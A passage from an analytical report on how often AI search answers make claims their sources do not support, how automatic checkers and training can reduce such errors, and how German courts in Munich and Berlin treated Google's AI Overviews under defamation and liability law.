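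Repeated tests by the same auditor are a better guide to change. The share of answers in which the BBC found significant problems fell from 51% in December 2024 to 37% in mid-2025, although the BBC had changed some of its methods and switched from paid to free versions of some products. Between Oumi's two rounds of tests, accuracy rose but support from the cited sources fell. Services may therefore be making fewer errors without making their answers easier to check.

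### From claims to answers

A small error rate per claim can mean a large one per answer. If each claim has a probability *p* of lacking support, and the claims in an answer are independent of each other, the chance that an answer of *n* claims contains at least one unsupported claim is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If each claim has a 5% chance of being unsupported, independently of the others, about 40% of answers with ten claims would contain at least one unsupported claim (1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup> = 0.401).

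The result depends heavily on independence. Suppose a service writes 1,000 answers of ten claims each, and 500 of the 10,000 claims have no support:

| How the 500 claims are spread | Answers with at least one |
|---|---|
| All in the same answers, ten in each | 50 (5%) |
| Independently | About 401 (40%) |
| Never more than one per answer | 500 (50%) |

So a rate of 5% per claim is compatible with anything from 5% to 50% of answers.

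Errors probably cluster. If the system retrieves a page about the wrong company, every claim from that page will be wrong in the same way. If the pages say very little, the model has several gaps to fill. And one unsupported claim can lead to another, as in the Alder Press answer, where the claim of "dubious practices" led to the claim of a fine.

The data from Xu and colleagues fit this. Their overviews had about 13 claims on average, and 11% of claims were unsupported. If errors were independent and every overview had 13 claims, 0.89<sup>13</sup>, or 22%, of overviews would have no errors. In fact, 41.9% had none. Differences in length explain some of this gap, since shorter overviews are more likely to have no errors. The worst overviews are stronger evidence. If errors were independent, more than half the claims would be unsupported in only about 0.02% of overviews with 13 claims, but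 2.7% of the overviews in the study were that bad. Some of those were probably weather forecasts whose pages had changed, in which case their errors clustered because of how the study measured support, not because of Google's answers.

The results for GPT-4o with web search also suggest that errors cluster in some answers. If each statement had an independent 30% chance of being wrong, 51% of two-statement answers would contain at least one error. Medical answers usually contain more statements, so the share would be higher, yet only about half of the model's answers were affected.

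Because errors cluster, more answers are free of them than the 40% calculation implies. Users who do get a flawed answer are worse off, because one failed claim is a sign that others nearby may fail too.

Confusing statements with whole answers can greatly distort a result. Xu and colleagues mention a 2025 evaluation in which 50% to 90% of "response statements" lacked full support. This appears to be the study by Wu and colleagues, whose range is for whole answers.

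### Why the rates don't form a ranking

These audits don't show that health overviews are four times as unreliable as overviews for trending searches, or that Perplexity's deep research invents nearly everything.

| Audit | What it counted | What it compared this with | Without support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | All extracted claims | Full text of every cited page | 11% |
| Oumi (February 2026) | All claims | Linked passages | 33% |
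| Agnoli and colleagues | Statements with a link | Linked pages | 43% (corrected) |
| Wu and colleagues (GPT-4o with search) | All statements | Cited sources | About 30% |
| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | Relevant statements | All listed sources | 12.5% to 97.5% |
| EBU | Whole answers | Journalists' judgement of the sourcing | 31% (significant problems) |

The evidence in the third column can change a verdict by itself. For example, an answer might claim that Alder Press's customers report late deliveries, with a link to the right page but to a passage about prices. Oumi's method would reject the claim, while Xu and colleagues would accept it. If the link went to a different cited page, Agnoli and colleagues would reject the claim too.

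None of the auditors of public services could see pages that a service retrieved but did not show. The share of claims unsupported by any retrieved page should therefore be somewhat lower than the auditors' figures.

The audits' results also depend on what they count. Claims without a link don't lower the support rate that Agnoli and colleagues report, so a service could improve that rate by removing the links from its weakest claims. Some audits count headings, greetings and advice, and others don't. The judges also differ, and include journalists and four different models. The next section examines how reliable automatic verdicts are. Running the judges from two of these audits on the same set of overviews would show how much of the gap between the audits' results comes from the judges.

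The rate an audit finds also depends on its questions. Some auditors choose questions that people really ask, and others choose questions that are likely to expose faults. The second kind is useful for finding weaknesses but can't give a rate for everyday use. *When fluency outpaces provenance* raises this objection to an audit that tested five chatbots on health with adversarial prompts, which are written to provoke errors. SimpleQA and the DeepTRACE debate questions fall in between, because they are harder or more slanted than most searches but aren't attacks.

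Most audits also capture each answer only once. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact instead asked several chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks, and its staff scored the repeated answers to 22 of those questions by hand. Many of the answers were reliable, but some models gave outdated information or presented a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere, and one stopped giving an answer that had previously been coherent. With enough questions, capturing each answer once can still give a fair average for a service, but it can't show how often a particular question gets a bad answer.

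For ordinary searches on popular subjects, the 11% from Xu and colleagues seems the best available estimate, because they used a large sample of real queries and their judge read whole pages. A plausible lower figure is about 5%. The rate is probably several times higher for long or difficult questions, though the audits give different figures.

### Claims that harm a named person or company

None of these audits gives a separate rate for damaging claims about named people or companies. The closest figure comes from a breakdown by topic, in which Xu and colleagues found support for 93.7% of claims in overviews about politics. These overviews often concern named people, but politicians trending on Google have thousands of pages written about them, and a claim about one of them may be harmless or flattering.

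The rate could well be higher for a little-known person or firm, since there are fewer pages about them and mix-ups with a namesake are more likely. But Google says it shows AI Overviews less often on sensitive subjects, which may keep some accusations from appearing. Without data, it isn't possible to tell which effect is larger.

The EBU's examples show that AI answers can go beyond their sources. ChatGPT wrote that Merseyside Police had reopened a murder investigation after a man's exoneration, but the BBC article it cited made clear that the new investigation had begun while his appeal was still under way. The journalist who rated the answer called this "materially unfair to Merseyside Police". Perplexity attributed invented quotations to a trade union and to Birmingham City Council during a strike. The broadcasters selected these cases as illustrations, so they can't be used to calculate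 a rate.

HealthBench suggests a way to measure this. For 2,065 of the questions that produced an overview, its doctors had named wrong or potentially harmful claims that an answer should avoid, and 22.2% of Google's overviews for those questions included at least one. A similar test for reputations could use a random sample of small firms and private individuals, with a record of what is publicly known about each. The auditors would ask ordinary questions about them, repeat each question over several weeks, and count the accusations that no source supports. They would also have to report how many answers they checked, because complaints alone can't show how often answers fail.

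Alder Press could learn little about its own risk from even a reliable average. Suppose one answer in 10,000 about small firms contained an invented accusation. Each firm might face one occasionally, or a few firms might face one almost every time a customer asked about them. The second pattern is more likely when the AI confuses a firm with another that has a similar name, because the same misleading page can turn up in repeated searches.

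## Whether an operator can check an answer against its sources

An operator can do more than the outside auditors in the previous section, who compared answers with the cited pages. It also has the prompt and the retrieved passages, and it can change an answer before anyone reads it. A German regional court, LG München I (2026), held that AI Overviews are Google's own content and assumed that Google can compare an overview with the pages behind it. Programs that make this comparison already exist, but they miss some unsupported claims and reject some sound ones. Their usefulness therefore depends on how many answers the operator checks and what it does with the results.

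### How a checker works

RT4CHART, a program by Yu and colleagues, is a well-documented example. It uses a language model for every judgement.

1. **Split the answer.** The model turns each sentence into claims that make sense by themselves, and keeps negations, numbers, dates and words such as "may". It doesn't see the retrieved pages at this stage, so they can't influence how it reads the answer.
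2. **Divide the pages.** The program cuts the retrieved text into windows of 25 sentences, each of which shares ten sentences with the next.
3. **Compare each claim with each window.** The model decides whether the window supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither. A contradiction in any window outweighs support elsewhere. Otherwise, one supporting window is enough.
4. **Compare each claim with the full text.** The model reads everything again, with the most relevant window as a hint. This step can find support that is spread over several windows, or correct a window that misleads out of context.
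5. **Judge the answer.** One failed claim is enough to flag the whole answer.

The operator then has to delete the failed claims, rewrite them or withhold the answer. For Alder Press, the result depends on how carefully the checker compares names:

| Claim | Closest text | If the checker compares full names | If it overlooks the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Known for dubious practices | Page B's warning | Fails | May pass |
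| 2. Late deliveries | Page A | Passes | Passes |
| 3. Bills businesses after phone calls | Page B | Fails | Passes |
| 4. Fined in 2023 | None | Fails | Fails |

Deleting the failed claims is simple, but it would leave the accusation about phone calls in place in the last column. Rewriting could save more of the answer. Claim 3 could become "Alder Register, an unrelated firm, bills businesses for directory entries", but only if the checker had noticed that there are two firms. A rewritten sentence is new text, so it needs another check. Withholding the answer protects Alder Press best, but the user loses the supported claim about late deliveries.

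### Why claim 3 can pass

The extract from Page B that the answering model received lacks the firm's full name. If the operator gives the checker only that extract, the checker has no evidence of a second firm.

Giving the checker all of Page B helps but doesn't guarantee a correct verdict. A window that contains the name "Alder Register" may offer no support for the claim, while another that contains only "the firm" may seem to support it. RT4CHART's rule for combining windows then counts the claim as supported, and only the second reading, of the full text, can correct the mistake.

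None of the studies discussed here measured how often checkers confuse similar names, but Yu and colleagues give one example of people missing such an error. A source called a plaintiff "Joe Doe", the model wrote "John Doe", and the original annotators of the test data didn't mark it.

A safer design would split claim 3 into two parts: that a firm called Alder bills businesses after phone calls, and that this firm is Alder Press. The second part would need its own evidence, such as a matching address, website or company registration number. Page B has no such evidence, so claim 3 would fail. Identity is harder to check in claims about private individuals, because a page about a person often gives little more than a name.

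### The RAGTruth benchmark

Researchers need answers with known faults to measure how well a checker works, and many use *RAGTruth*. It has 17,790 answers by six models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Mistral-7B and three sizes of Llama 2. The models answered questions, summarised texts or turned structured data into prose, always from supplied material. Annotators classified each fault as a conflict with the source or as baseless, and as evident or subtle.

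The faults are much more common in some models' answers than in others'. Shen (2026) reports in *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that 29.6% of the 5,767 answers in the question-answering part have at least one fault, but the rate is 4.4% for GPT-4 and 51.2% for Llama-2-7B. A checker might therefore score fairly well on the pooled answers just by recognising the weaker models' style.

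The original annotators also missed many faults. Yu and colleagues used a language model to pick out 1,546 answers whose labels seemed wrong, and two of the researchers then reviewed these answers and marked 3,540 more passages. About 39% of these passages were generalisations beyond the source, 25% were errors of number or logic, and 18% were inferences presented as facts. In one case, the source reported that 100 people were ill, 95 passengers and 5 crew, but the answer gave "100 passengers and 5 crew".

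The corrected set, RAGTruth-Enhance, is better but may favour checkers that use language models, because a language model chose which answers to review. In a spot check of 70 answers that the model had not chosen, over 98% of the labels were correct, which suggests that the bias is small.

### What current checkers catch

A checker's precision is the share of the answers it flags that are faulty, and its recall is the share of faulty answers that it flags. Yu and colleagues tested RT4CHART with two judging models and compared it with other checkers. These included Vectara's commercial checker, which scores a whole answer, and LettuceDetect, a model trained to mark unsupported words. They used RAGTruth-Enhance and RAGTruth++, a smaller dataset that other researchers had relabelled.

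| Checker | RAGTruth++ (408 answers): precision / recall | RAGTruth-Enhance (2,675 answers): precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
| RT4CHART with GPT-4o mini | 85% / 72% | 78% / 92% |
| RT4CHART with GLM-4.7 | 81% / 98% | 66% / 99% |
| Vectara | 100% / 27% | 89% / 61% |
| LettuceDetect | 92% / 23% | 91% / 55% |

RT4CHART finds far more of the faulty answers than the other two but also raises more false alarms. When GLM-4.7 replaces its cheap judge, GPT-4o mini, RT4CHART finds nearly all the faulty answers, but its precision drops further.

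A precision of 78% is less impressive than it sounds because most of these answers are faulty. The relabelling added 676 faulty answers and raised the total to 1.68 times the original number, which implies that roughly 60% of the answers have a fault. Out of 1,000 such answers, 600 would be faulty, and RT4CHART with GPT-4o mini would catch 552 of them. At 78.1% precision, it would flag 707 answers in total, so 155 of the 400 sound answers, or 39%, would be false alarms. With GLM-4.7, the share is about three quarters. Some of these alarms may be real faults that the reviewers also missed, but an operator couldn't withhold every flagged answer and still offer a useful product.

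RT4CHART also locates faults imprecisely. On RAGTruth-Enhance, it marked 59% of the unsupported text, but only 40% of the text it marked was unsupported. It tends to mark whole sentences, so an operator that deleted everything it marked would remove more supported text than unsupported text. Yu and colleagues say it can also miss shifts in certainty, such as "may" becoming "is", and can flag sound answers when the pages repeat or contradict each other. They recommend using it to decide which answers people should review first, but not to replace human review when the stakes are high.

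### Cheaper signals

Bouke tested a method that needs no trained checker. A language model computes how likely each sentence of a finished answer is, first with the retrieved pages and then without them. For a sentence of *n* tokens *y*<sub>1</sub>, …, *y*<sub>n</sub> and pages *c*,

gap = (1/*n*) Σ<sub>t</sub> [ log *p*(*y*<sub>t</sub> | *c*, earlier tokens) − log *p*(*y*<sub>t</sub> | earlier tokens) ]

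A sentence with a small gap is suspicious because it hardly depends on the pages. The table gives the AUC for single sentences, where guessing would again score 0.5. TofuEval contains summaries of meetings, and RAGBench contains short answers to factual questions.

| Method | RAGTruth | TofuEval | RAGBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap, computed with a 14-billion-parameter model | 0.745 | 0.700 | 0.603 |
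| MiniCheck, a trained fact-checking model | 0.831 | 0.788 | 0.647 |
| A 14-billion-parameter language model as judge | 0.853 | 0.881 | 0.714 |

The judge was the most accurate on all three sets. The gap, run with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, needed only about one forty-seventh of the judge's computation and still reached 0.717 on *RAGTruth*. MiniCheck needed slightly more than a thirtieth of the judge's computation and did much better, so an operator who can run a trained checker has little reason to choose the gap.

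For claim 3, the gap is misleading. Suppose that "directory" has a probability of 0.70 with Page B in the prompt and 0.01 without it (invented figures). The word then contributes ln 70, or 4.2, to the sum. This makes the sentence look well supported even though it depends on the wrong page, because the method measures only dependence on a page. Bouke advises using the method to highlight doubtful sentences for a person to review rather than to filter them out, since a filter could suppress correct statements without anyone noticing.

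Shen tested whether similarity of meaning could reveal unsupported answers. The program builds a graph that links each answer sentence to every retrieved passage if their embeddings have a cosine similarity of at least 0.4. It links the passages to each other and to the question by the same rule. The score is high when most sentences have links and falls when many have none, so a well-supported answer should score higher than a hallucinated one.

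For the Llama 2 models it did, slightly. For the other three models, hallucinated answers scored higher. The table shows the average score of supported answers minus that of hallucinated ones:

| Model | Similarity of at least 0.4 | Similarity of at least 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | +0.029 | +0.092 |
| Llama-2-7B | +0.016 | +0.037 |
| Llama-2-70B | +0.007 | +0.041 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.010 | +0.094 |
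| GPT-3.5 | −0.008 | +0.102 |
| GPT-4 | −0.038 | +0.019 |

Shen explains the reversal by saying that stronger models hallucinate in language close to the source. One GPT-4 answer about cleaning a laptop keyboard got the highest possible score even though it included an unsupported step. The explanation is plausible, but the reversal is weak evidence for it. The reversal disappears at the higher threshold, and Shen defends 0.4 partly because the split between model families is clearest there, which is circular. The test also included only 146 GPT-4 answers, about six of which would be faulty at GPT-4's overall error rate.

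The study shows that embedding similarity is a poor test of whether a source supports a sentence. Over all six models, the AUC was 0.556, barely better than guessing. The procedure in Google's 2023 patent also uses the distance between embeddings to attach links to finished sentences, so such a link is weak evidence that an operator has checked the sentence.

### Errors at the scale of a search engine

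Suppose, to keep the arithmetic easy, that a service writes a million answers a day about named people and companies, that 1% of them contain an accusation no source supports, and that the other 99% are sound. The first checker below is also hypothetical, while the second has the rates estimated above for RT4CHART with GPT-4o mini.

| | Catches 90%, false alarms on 5% | Catches 92%, false alarms on 39% |
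|---|---|---|
| Accusations caught | 9,000 | 9,200 |
| Accusations missed | 1,000 | 800 |
| Sound answers flagged | 49,500 | 386,100 |
| Share of flags that are right | 15% | 2.3% |

Even the better checker is wrong about most of the answers it flags, because sound answers outnumber bad ones by 99 to 1. With *b* for the share of bad answers, *r* for recall and *f* for the false-alarm rate, the share of correct flags is

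*rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

An operator might accept 49,500 unnecessary removals a day to prevent 9,000 false accusations, since a user who gets ordinary search results instead loses little. Checking every answer can greatly reduce the harm, but 1,000 false accusations a day would still reach the public.

### Delay, refusals and lost inferences

Yu and colleagues put the cost of RT4CHART with GPT-4o mini at about one US cent per answer. If Google's five trillion searches a year produced AI Overviews at the 13.7% rate that Xu and colleagues found for trending queries, checking every Overview would cost about $7 billion a year at that price. Google would pay less if it ran the checks on its own hardware, and less again if it checked only answers about identifiable people and firms.

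Checking also takes time. An answer with 13 claims (the average in Xu and colleagues' data) and 100 sentences of source text would need 78 comparisons with windows and 13 with the full text. A service can run many of these at once, but the second reading has to wait for the first, and no sentence can appear until its check is complete. A short delay seems reasonable for a question like "Is Alder Press a scam?", but someone looking up a shop's opening hours may not want to wait.

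Strict rules would also withhold a lot of useful material. In Xu and colleagues' sample, 58% of overviews had at least one unsupported claim, usually a harmless one. An operator that followed RT4CHART's last step literally would withhold all of those overviews. Even a perfect checker would remove correct statements that rest on common knowledge, such as the number of Jack Nicklaus's Masters wins. An operator could allow such statements and apply the strict standard only to accusations of crime, fraud or dishonesty, where a mistake does the most damage.

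### Checking one answer after a complaint

A complaint makes an answer easier for the operator to check, because it identifies one statement and one company and often explains the error. Alder Press would write that it has never sold directory entries and that Alder Register is another firm. A person could then read Page B in a few minutes and see that the complaint is right.

The checker's flags are also more likely to be correct when it checks answers that people have complained about, because bad answers are far more common among them. Suppose that 1,000 people complain and half of them are right, again an assumption. The same hypothetical checker, with a 5% false-alarm rate, would catch 450 of the 500 bad answers and wrongly flag 25 sound ones, so 95% of its flags would be correct, compared with 15% before.

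The operator needs a record of the answer and of the pages used. Removing one answer isn't enough if the next search repeats the accusation in other words, so the operator could store the correction and compare every later answer about Alder Press with it. This means checking answers in advance, but only for one known error, which is much easier than checking for all possible ones. The stored correction also includes the fact that the two firms are different, which Page B's extract lacked.

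The Munich case shows that this can work slowly. The publishers' lawyers complained to Google by letter and email on 2 February 2026. Google replied the same day that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address and pointed to an online form, which the publishers then used. They say a search on 10 February still produced a largely similar overview. On 24 February, Google asked for more information. Later overviews included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious firm. Google may have intervened, or a new set of pages may have led to a better answer. Either way, the product was able to tell the two names apart.

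### Training models to stay with their pages

A developer can train the model to write fewer unsupported claims instead of catching them afterwards. Jia, Chang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* that the usual reward hardly discourages additions. If a model is asked when the Eiffel Tower was completed, and it answers "1889" and then adds the number of rivets, it gets credit for the date even if the supplied passage never mentions rivets.

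They trained a system with three parts, which plan the search, select passages and write the answer. All three share one reward:

*R* = F1 − 0.08 × *H*

F1 measures how closely the words of the answer match those of a reference answer. *H* is a risk score between 0 and 1. A small additional model, the critic, computes it from measurements of the answering model's attention heads. Raising the risk from 0.1 to 0.9 increases the penalty by 0.064 points, which is small compared with the reward for a correct answer.

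For *RAGTruth* questions, the table shows the share of answers that GPT-4o-mini judged to contain an unsupported claim. The comparison system is the most similar existing system, which was trained without the penalty.

| Model | Comparison system | With the risk penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 32.0% | 21.2% |
| Llama3-8B | 30.3% | 24.7% |
| Llama2-13B | 31.0% | 27.7% |

A second automatic judge gave similar rates for the new system on the two models it checked. Answers also matched the references slightly better on average, so the gain in support didn't make them less correct. But the two systems may differ in more than the penalty. Jia and colleagues removed the critic in a separate test but reported only the effect on correctness, so it isn't clear how much of the drop in unsupported claims the penalty caused.

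The critic also learned to recognise whether an answer was true, rather than whether source passages supported it, because its training data were pairs of true and false answers without those passages. In one example, the question was why a Russian grand duke's wife had died, and none of the selected passages gave a cause. The model answered "not mentioned", which was right given those passages, but the critic gave the answer a high risk score, so the system penalised it. The answer also counted as incorrect because the reference answer was "stroke". Training of this kind can reduce additions overall and still make a model less likely to report that its pages lack the answer.

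### Developers' rules for their models

Developers also publish general rules for how their models should behave. OpenAI revised its rules, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. The revised rules follow five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

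Three of the five values described in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) apply to search answers. Honesty and transparency require a model to be truthful about what it knows, what it does and what it is uncertain about. Harm minimisation includes considering the foreseeable consequences of its actions, and care includes doing work that people can rely on. A model that followed these values wouldn't tell a customer, without any basis, that Alder Press was fined. It could say that it had found two complaints about late magazines and no record of a fine.

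An answer can still be honest without support from its sources. A model that correctly remembered a fine could honestly report it even if no retrieved page mentioned it. Google set a stricter standard in 2025, when it said that AI Overviews are meant to show only information backed by high-quality web results.

OpenAI acknowledges that its current models don't yet fully meet the revised rules, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the two versions and finds them similar in philosophy and in practice, so the revision may not change much by itself. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presented a set of tests for how well models follow the Spec, whose default behaviours cover honesty and factuality. But rules for a model can't correct what the rest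 of the service gives it, so a model that follows all of them could still write claim 3 in good faith if the extract says only "Alder".

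## Whose statement an AI overview is: the Munich and Berlin rulings

If Alder Press sued over the claim that it bills businesses after phone calls, a German court would have to decide whose statement the claim is. If it is the statement of the law firm that wrote Page B, the operator has only helped people find it and can usually wait for a complaint before acting. If it is the operator's own statement, the operator is responsible for it much as a newspaper is for its articles. Two German regional courts considered this question within four days of each other in 2026. The Munich court found that an AI Overview was Google's own statement, while the Berlin court found that Google's AI answers were not.

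### Own, adopted and third-party content

German courts distinguish what an operator publishes by how closely it belongs to the operator:

- Own content is what the operator itself states.
- Adopted content comes from someone else, but the operator has visibly taken responsibility for it.
- Third-party content is what the operator merely stores or helps people find.

An operator is responsible for content it adopts as if it had written that content itself. Whether it has adopted the content depends on how a reasonable average user would see the page as a whole. The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest court for civil cases, says judges should be cautious about assuming that an operator has adopted content.

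The distinction matters because of section 1004 of the German Civil Code, which courts use to stop violations of personality rights. These rights protect a person's reputation, among other things, and companies have a similar right. As LG München I explains, a claim under section 1004 can be brought against two kinds of "interferer" (*Störer*). A direct interferer causes the violation by its own conduct. An indirect interferer willingly contributes to someone else's violation despite having had the legal means to prevent it. Neither has to be at fault.

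### Autocomplete and search results

Both sides in Munich relied on two earlier rulings of the Federal Court of Justice about search engines.

The first, of 14 May 2013 (VI ZR 269/12), concerned autocomplete, the function that suggests further words as a user types. Google's software produces the suggestions by processing users' search data, so the court regarded them as Google's own and held it responsible for them in principle. But the court also held that a company that fails to prevent harm is liable only if it could have prevented the harm and could reasonably be expected to do so. For autocomplete, a company is usually liable only after it learns of the violation.

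The second ruling, of 27 February 2018 (VI ZR 489/16), concerned ordinary search results, which only make other people's pages findable. The court held that operators have no general duty to check those pages, because such a duty would endanger search engines, and people couldn't make sensible use of the internet without them. Operators also have no contact with the pages' authors, so they can't investigate what the authors wrote. An operator therefore has to act only after a specific complaint about a violation that is obvious at first sight.

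The 2013 ruling shows that a statement can be the operator's own even if the operator has no duty to act until someone complains. The Munich judges returned to this possibility.

### The overview about Verlagshaus24

The first claimant in Munich is a publishing house with 12 imprints and an online shop called Verlagshaus24. The second belongs to the same house and publishes books and magazines on technology and history under the name GeraMond. When someone typed the shop's name into Google, autocomplete suggested adding "Betrugsmasche", German for "scam".

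On 20 January 2026, a search for both words produced an AI Overview, which LG München I reproduces. It began with "Yes" and said that Verlagshaus24, or "GeraMont Verlag" (a misspelling of the imprint), was known for dubious business practices. It linked the shop to two other firms and to subscription traps, in which people sign up for paid subscriptions without realising it. It also claimed that the publisher often changed its name, asked for money from customers who had already paid, didn't unlock paid digital content, was hard to reach by phone and ignored letters. Under the heading "What you can do", it advised readers not to pay unjustified demands and to get help from a lawyer.

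A search six days later produced a different text, which stated that the shop was also known by the name of one of the other firms. It also described unexpected bills for company entries and "Premium Gold" packages after phone calls that many people couldn't remember.

The overviews cited a law firm's warning about another business. The warning didn't mention either publisher, so this was an entity mix-up like claim 3 of the Alder Press answer.

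The publishers complained to Google in February and demanded a declaration that it would not repeat the text, with a penalty if it did, but Google didn't sign. In court, Google argued that it had only displayed other people's information and had to act only on obvious violations. It said the complaints hadn't shown an obvious violation, because it couldn't know whether the publishers were connected to the other firms. It pointed to bad customer reviews and complaints in discussion forums. It also argued that the text had since changed through machine learning, so there was no longer any urgency or danger of repetition.

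Google disputed that the overviews had appeared. The publishers proved it with emails that had the overviews attached and with a printout of the first results page from a later search. They might have lost without this evidence.

After a hearing on 23 April, the court ruled on 28 May 2026 (26 O 869/26). It prohibited Google from repeating eight claims about the first publisher and seven about the second, as the overviews had presented them. The eighth claim, about the phone calls, concerned only the first publisher. For each violation, Google risks a fine of up to €250,000, or its managers risk up to six months' detention. Google has to pay 80% of the court fees and each publisher 10%. The court refused to limit the order to Germany, because EU rules provide for other member states to recognise such decisions.

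The order is a preliminary injunction, a provisional measure from a fast procedure. The parties only have to make their facts credible, for instance with a sworn statement, rather than prove them fully. The publishers submitted a sworn statement that they had no connection with the other firms. It came from the Association of German Publishers and Booksellers, according to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*. Google offered nothing specific to rebut it, so the court assumed for these proceedings that there was no connection. The order stops the claims but awards no damages, and the court didn't need to find that Google had been careless.

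### Why the court called the overview Google's own

LG München I bases its conclusion mainly on four premises (the paragraph numbers are the judgment's):

1. The AI presents the search results in its own words and with its own structure (34).
2. Google introduced the AI, and only Google can influence its algorithms (34).
3. The overview makes statements that none of the linked pages make (35).
4. People don't need AI Overviews to use the internet (40).

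The judges concluded that Google was a direct interferer and couldn't claim the protection that search engines have for links. They added that Google could check an overview against its sources, that links don't excuse a false statement, and that the publishers would otherwise have lacked adequate protection.

For the first premise, the court pointed to the opening "Yes", which endorses the accusation in the query, to headings such as "Characteristics of the alleged scam", and to the advice at the end. No linked page arranged the material this way. This premise is very broad, because nearly every AI Overview rewords and rearranges its sources. If it were enough on its own, even an overview that followed its sources faithfully would be Google's own statement.

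The second premise establishes that Google can stop the statement, which is what an injunction requires. Section 1004 doesn't require intent, so the premise doesn't need to show that Google chose or foresaw this particular sentence. Nobody else could have changed the overview. The law firm could hardly have corrected a page that was accurate and didn't mention the publishers.

The third premise, which the court introduced with the words "above all", is the strongest. No linked page connected the publishers with the other firm or contained the claim that they often switched between such names. A statement that appears on none of the pages can't be a mere display of other people's content, whether or not summaries in general are.

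The judges compared the overviews only with the pages that Google had linked. They had no list of every page the system had retrieved, and Google doesn't seem to have offered one. Google did submit forum posts that discussed changes to a publisher's name and web addresses, so part of the claim about names may have had some basis elsewhere on the web. Nothing in the judgment suggests that the claimed connection to the other firms did.

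The court also remarked that an ordinary search would probably not have shown the law firm's article so prominently, since the article doesn't mention the publishers. The court didn't examine whether one of the system's additional searches had found the article, but its point holds either way, because Google's software connected the article with the publishers.

The fourth premise is the weakest. The court accepted that search engines deserve special treatment because people need them, but found that links already make the web usable. Autocomplete isn't essential either, yet the Federal Court of Justice limited Google's responsibility for it to cases Google knew about. The Munich judges also distinguished the two on the ground that autocomplete helps a user ask a question, while an overview answers it. That difference seems a better reason for stricter rules than that people could do without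 overviews.

### Opinions without a believer

German law protects opinions, even harsh or poorly reasoned ones, much more strongly than false statements of fact. The court classed the statement that the publishers were "known for" dubious practices as an opinion, although it included the factual claim that many people knew of such practices.

Google still lost on this point. The opinion rested mainly on the supposed connection with the other firms, which the court treated as false. The judges also gave less weight to Google's freedom of expression because an algorithm had produced the text, which therefore didn't express anyone's conviction. In their view, offering AI search is mainly a commercial activity and only secondarily a contribution to public debate.

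Alder Press could use the same argument against the claim that it is "known for dubious practices". The operator would have to name true facts about Alder Press that support the claim, and two late magazines would hardly be enough.

### Claims that may have come from customers

The judges conceded that four of the claims they prohibited might have come from individual reviews (paragraphs 80 to 82). These claims were that the publishers kept demanding money after payment, changed names to avoid identification, failed to unlock digital content, and couldn't be reached.

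They gave two reasons. First, the claims were damaging, so Google had to provide credible evidence that they were true, and anonymous reviews weren't enough. Second, Google couldn't argue that it had merely linked to the reviews, because it had adopted their content by basing its own statements on them, in words that the reviews didn't contain.

As a result, the same criticism has a different legal status on a review site than in an AI Overview. The court noted that a review site doesn't have to check a customer's complaint until someone notifies it of a violation. But once an AI Overview restates the complaint as its own claim, Google has to be able to back it up.

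This part of the ruling would cover even a close paraphrase of a source, as long as the wording was new, the claim was damaging and Google couldn't support it. The overview wouldn't have to go beyond its source, for example by turning one customer's complaint into a general statement. An operator could reduce the risk of liability by keeping the attribution, as in "two customers complained of late deliveries", but the court didn't consider a sentence of that kind.

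### What the court refused or left open

The court didn't decide whether Google has to check an overview before anyone complains. In paragraph 45, it wrote that one might consider requiring a check only after notice. It didn't need to settle this because the publishers had undisputedly complained, by email and through the online form. But it rejected the other limit from the 2018 ruling, so Google has to examine a complaint even if the violation isn't obvious.

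| | Whose content it is | When the operator has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Search results (2018) | Other people's | After notice of an obvious violation |
| Autocomplete (2013) | The operator's own | Usually once it knows of the violation |
| AI Overview (Munich, 2026) | The operator's own | After notice at the latest, even if the violation isn't obvious |

The ruling is firm authority only for cases in which the operator received a complaint. Calling Google a direct interferer suggests that it is responsible from the moment the overview appears, but paragraph 45 makes that less certain.

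The court also refused two of the publishers' requests. One concerned a claim that they worked with a certain debt collection agency. Many respectable companies use such agencies, and the court didn't find the claim damaging enough to make Google show that it was true. Instead, the publishers had to show credibly that it was false, and their sworn statement didn't mention it. A claim is therefore not unlawful merely because it goes beyond the sources.

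The other request was about the statement that the publishers "sell subscriptions in a dubious way and collect debts". The court found that neither overview contained this statement and that readers could at most infer it (paragraph 91). Freedom of expression protects such inferences. A court can prohibit an implied statement only if it is a statement of fact and readers are bound to infer it from the text.

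This refusal is hard to reconcile with the overview that LG München I reproduces. Its last sentence advises extreme caution with Verlagshaus24 because this is a known scam that sells subscriptions in a dubious way and collects debts. The publishers wanted to stop almost word for word this statement. The judges may have thought that the sentence described the scam and not the publishers, but they didn't explain this.

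The rule about implied statements would also make it hard for Alder Press to stop the implied claim that the fine was for the bills. Alder Press would have to show that readers could hardly understand the text in any other way.

### Protection under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU regulation of 2022, limits the liability of services that carry other people's content. Such a service is usually liable only if it knows of a violation and then fails to remove or block the content, as SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026) explains.

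LG München I held that the protection in Article 6(1) of the DSA doesn't rule out an injunction, even against a service that only hosts content, because Article 6(4) allows national courts to order a service to end or prevent a violation (paragraph 28). It also held that Google couldn't rely on this protection because it hadn't acted merely as a host (paragraph 47).

The first answer would have been enough to keep the DSA from blocking the injunction in this case. The second matters more for future cases, particularly claims for damages, where no rule like Article 6(4) would help the claimant. If an AI Overview is Google's own content, the DSA's protection for hosts doesn't cover it. A preliminary injunction from a regional court is a fairly weak basis for that conclusion, and no ruling by the EU's Court of Justice on AI Overviews supports it so far.

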